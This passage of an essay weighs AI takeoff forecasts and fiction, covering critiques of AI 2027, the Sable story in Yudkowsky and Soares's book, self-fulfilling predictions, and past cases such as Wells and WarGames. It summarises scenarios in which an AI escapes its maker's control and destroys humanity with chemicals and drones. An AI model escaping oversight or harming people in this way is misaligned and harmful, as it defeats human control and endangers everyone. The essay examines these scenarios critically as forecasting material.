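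Critics think the story form of *AI 2027* makes its forecast look stronger than it is. The Week's *The god in the machine* quotes Brian Chau, head of the AI nonprofit Alliance for the Future, who said it reads "like confessions from a psychiatric ward". Besides this insult, he raised a real objection by arguing that innovation in AI is getting harder, which is the subject of the estimates of r. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that so many separate things have to happen on time that the chance of all of them happening by 2027 is tiny.

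Kokotajlo had partly answered this in advance. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in 2021, he said he was aiming for a future history for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that seemed clearly more plausible. By this standard, a tiny probability isn't a fault, because every detailed account of the future has one, including whichever turns out to be true. The standard is fair for comparing stories, but it gives no reason to believe the general claim that takeoff will be fast. Support for that claim has to come from the models behind the story.

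Readers may also remember the wrong part of a story. *AI 2027* has two endings, but *The Week* describes only the one in which AI sprays the world with chemicals in 2030 and drones hunt down the survivors. Someone who read only that summary would not know the other ending exists.

The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes the control of its maker, a fictional company called Galvanic, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the story as a forecast of how events would go. They compare the situation to a game against a very strong chess program, which a beginner can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

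The comparison is a good defence of leaving the details open, but it assumes what is in dispute. The beginner knows the program is far stronger because it has won countless games. The takeoff debate is about whether an AI would become that much stronger than everyone trying to stop it, and do so before they could respond. Clara Collier's review in the magazine *Asterisk* makes a related complaint, that the book depends on a sudden leap in AI ability but does little to argue for one. The story can show what might follow such a leap, but not how likely it is.

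Scenarios can also be useful without being likely. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of human-level AI with military planning. Defence planners may disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and requires preparation in advance. On this view, a government could rehearse its response to a secret AI project without deciding whether the bunker picture is the best forecast. Rehearsing only that scenario would be a mistake, because a plan for finding a hidden laboratory would help little if five companies announced superintelligence in the same spring.

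### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can change what it describes, because the people building AI read it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies then planned around it, and the industry used it as a baseline in its official roadmaps. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve.

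Expectations about takeoff could work similarly. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to get there first. In 1993, Vinge had already listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would produce superhuman intelligence. In the version of the story that Nautilus printed, the Omegas go ahead because they are convinced that otherwise someone less idealistic will do it first. If enough governments believed that the first project to reach human-level AI would win everything within weeks, they might put their best researchers in guarded sites, and the bunker picture would become more accurate because people had believed it.

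A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Fear of a hidden project might lead to laws that require companies to report their internal models, and then no project could stay hidden for long. People would later say that the warning had been wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so many of them can make the same error at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

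### When fiction gave useful warning

Stories have sometimes led people to take a danger seriously before there was much evidence of it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He understood what it could lead to partly because of the novel, and he asked the British Admiralty to keep his patent secret.

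In June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. The following year, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

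*Transcendence* served a similar purpose despite poor reviews. When it came out, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be a very serious mistake. Russell thought that parts of the film's technology were hopeless, but that its basic premise of superhuman AI was quite possible.

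This kind of dismissal was still common ten years later. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treated human-level AI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the leading companies were seriously pursuing it.

A claim's resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against it, because writers have imagined so many futures that almost any real one will resemble some story. The six works compared here alone include a secret machine, a public one, a slow spread and a sudden departure. Wells got the physics of his atomic bombs wrong by having them explode for days, and his pilots dropped them by hand from open aeroplanes, but a reader who rejected the whole idea because of these details would have been wrong.
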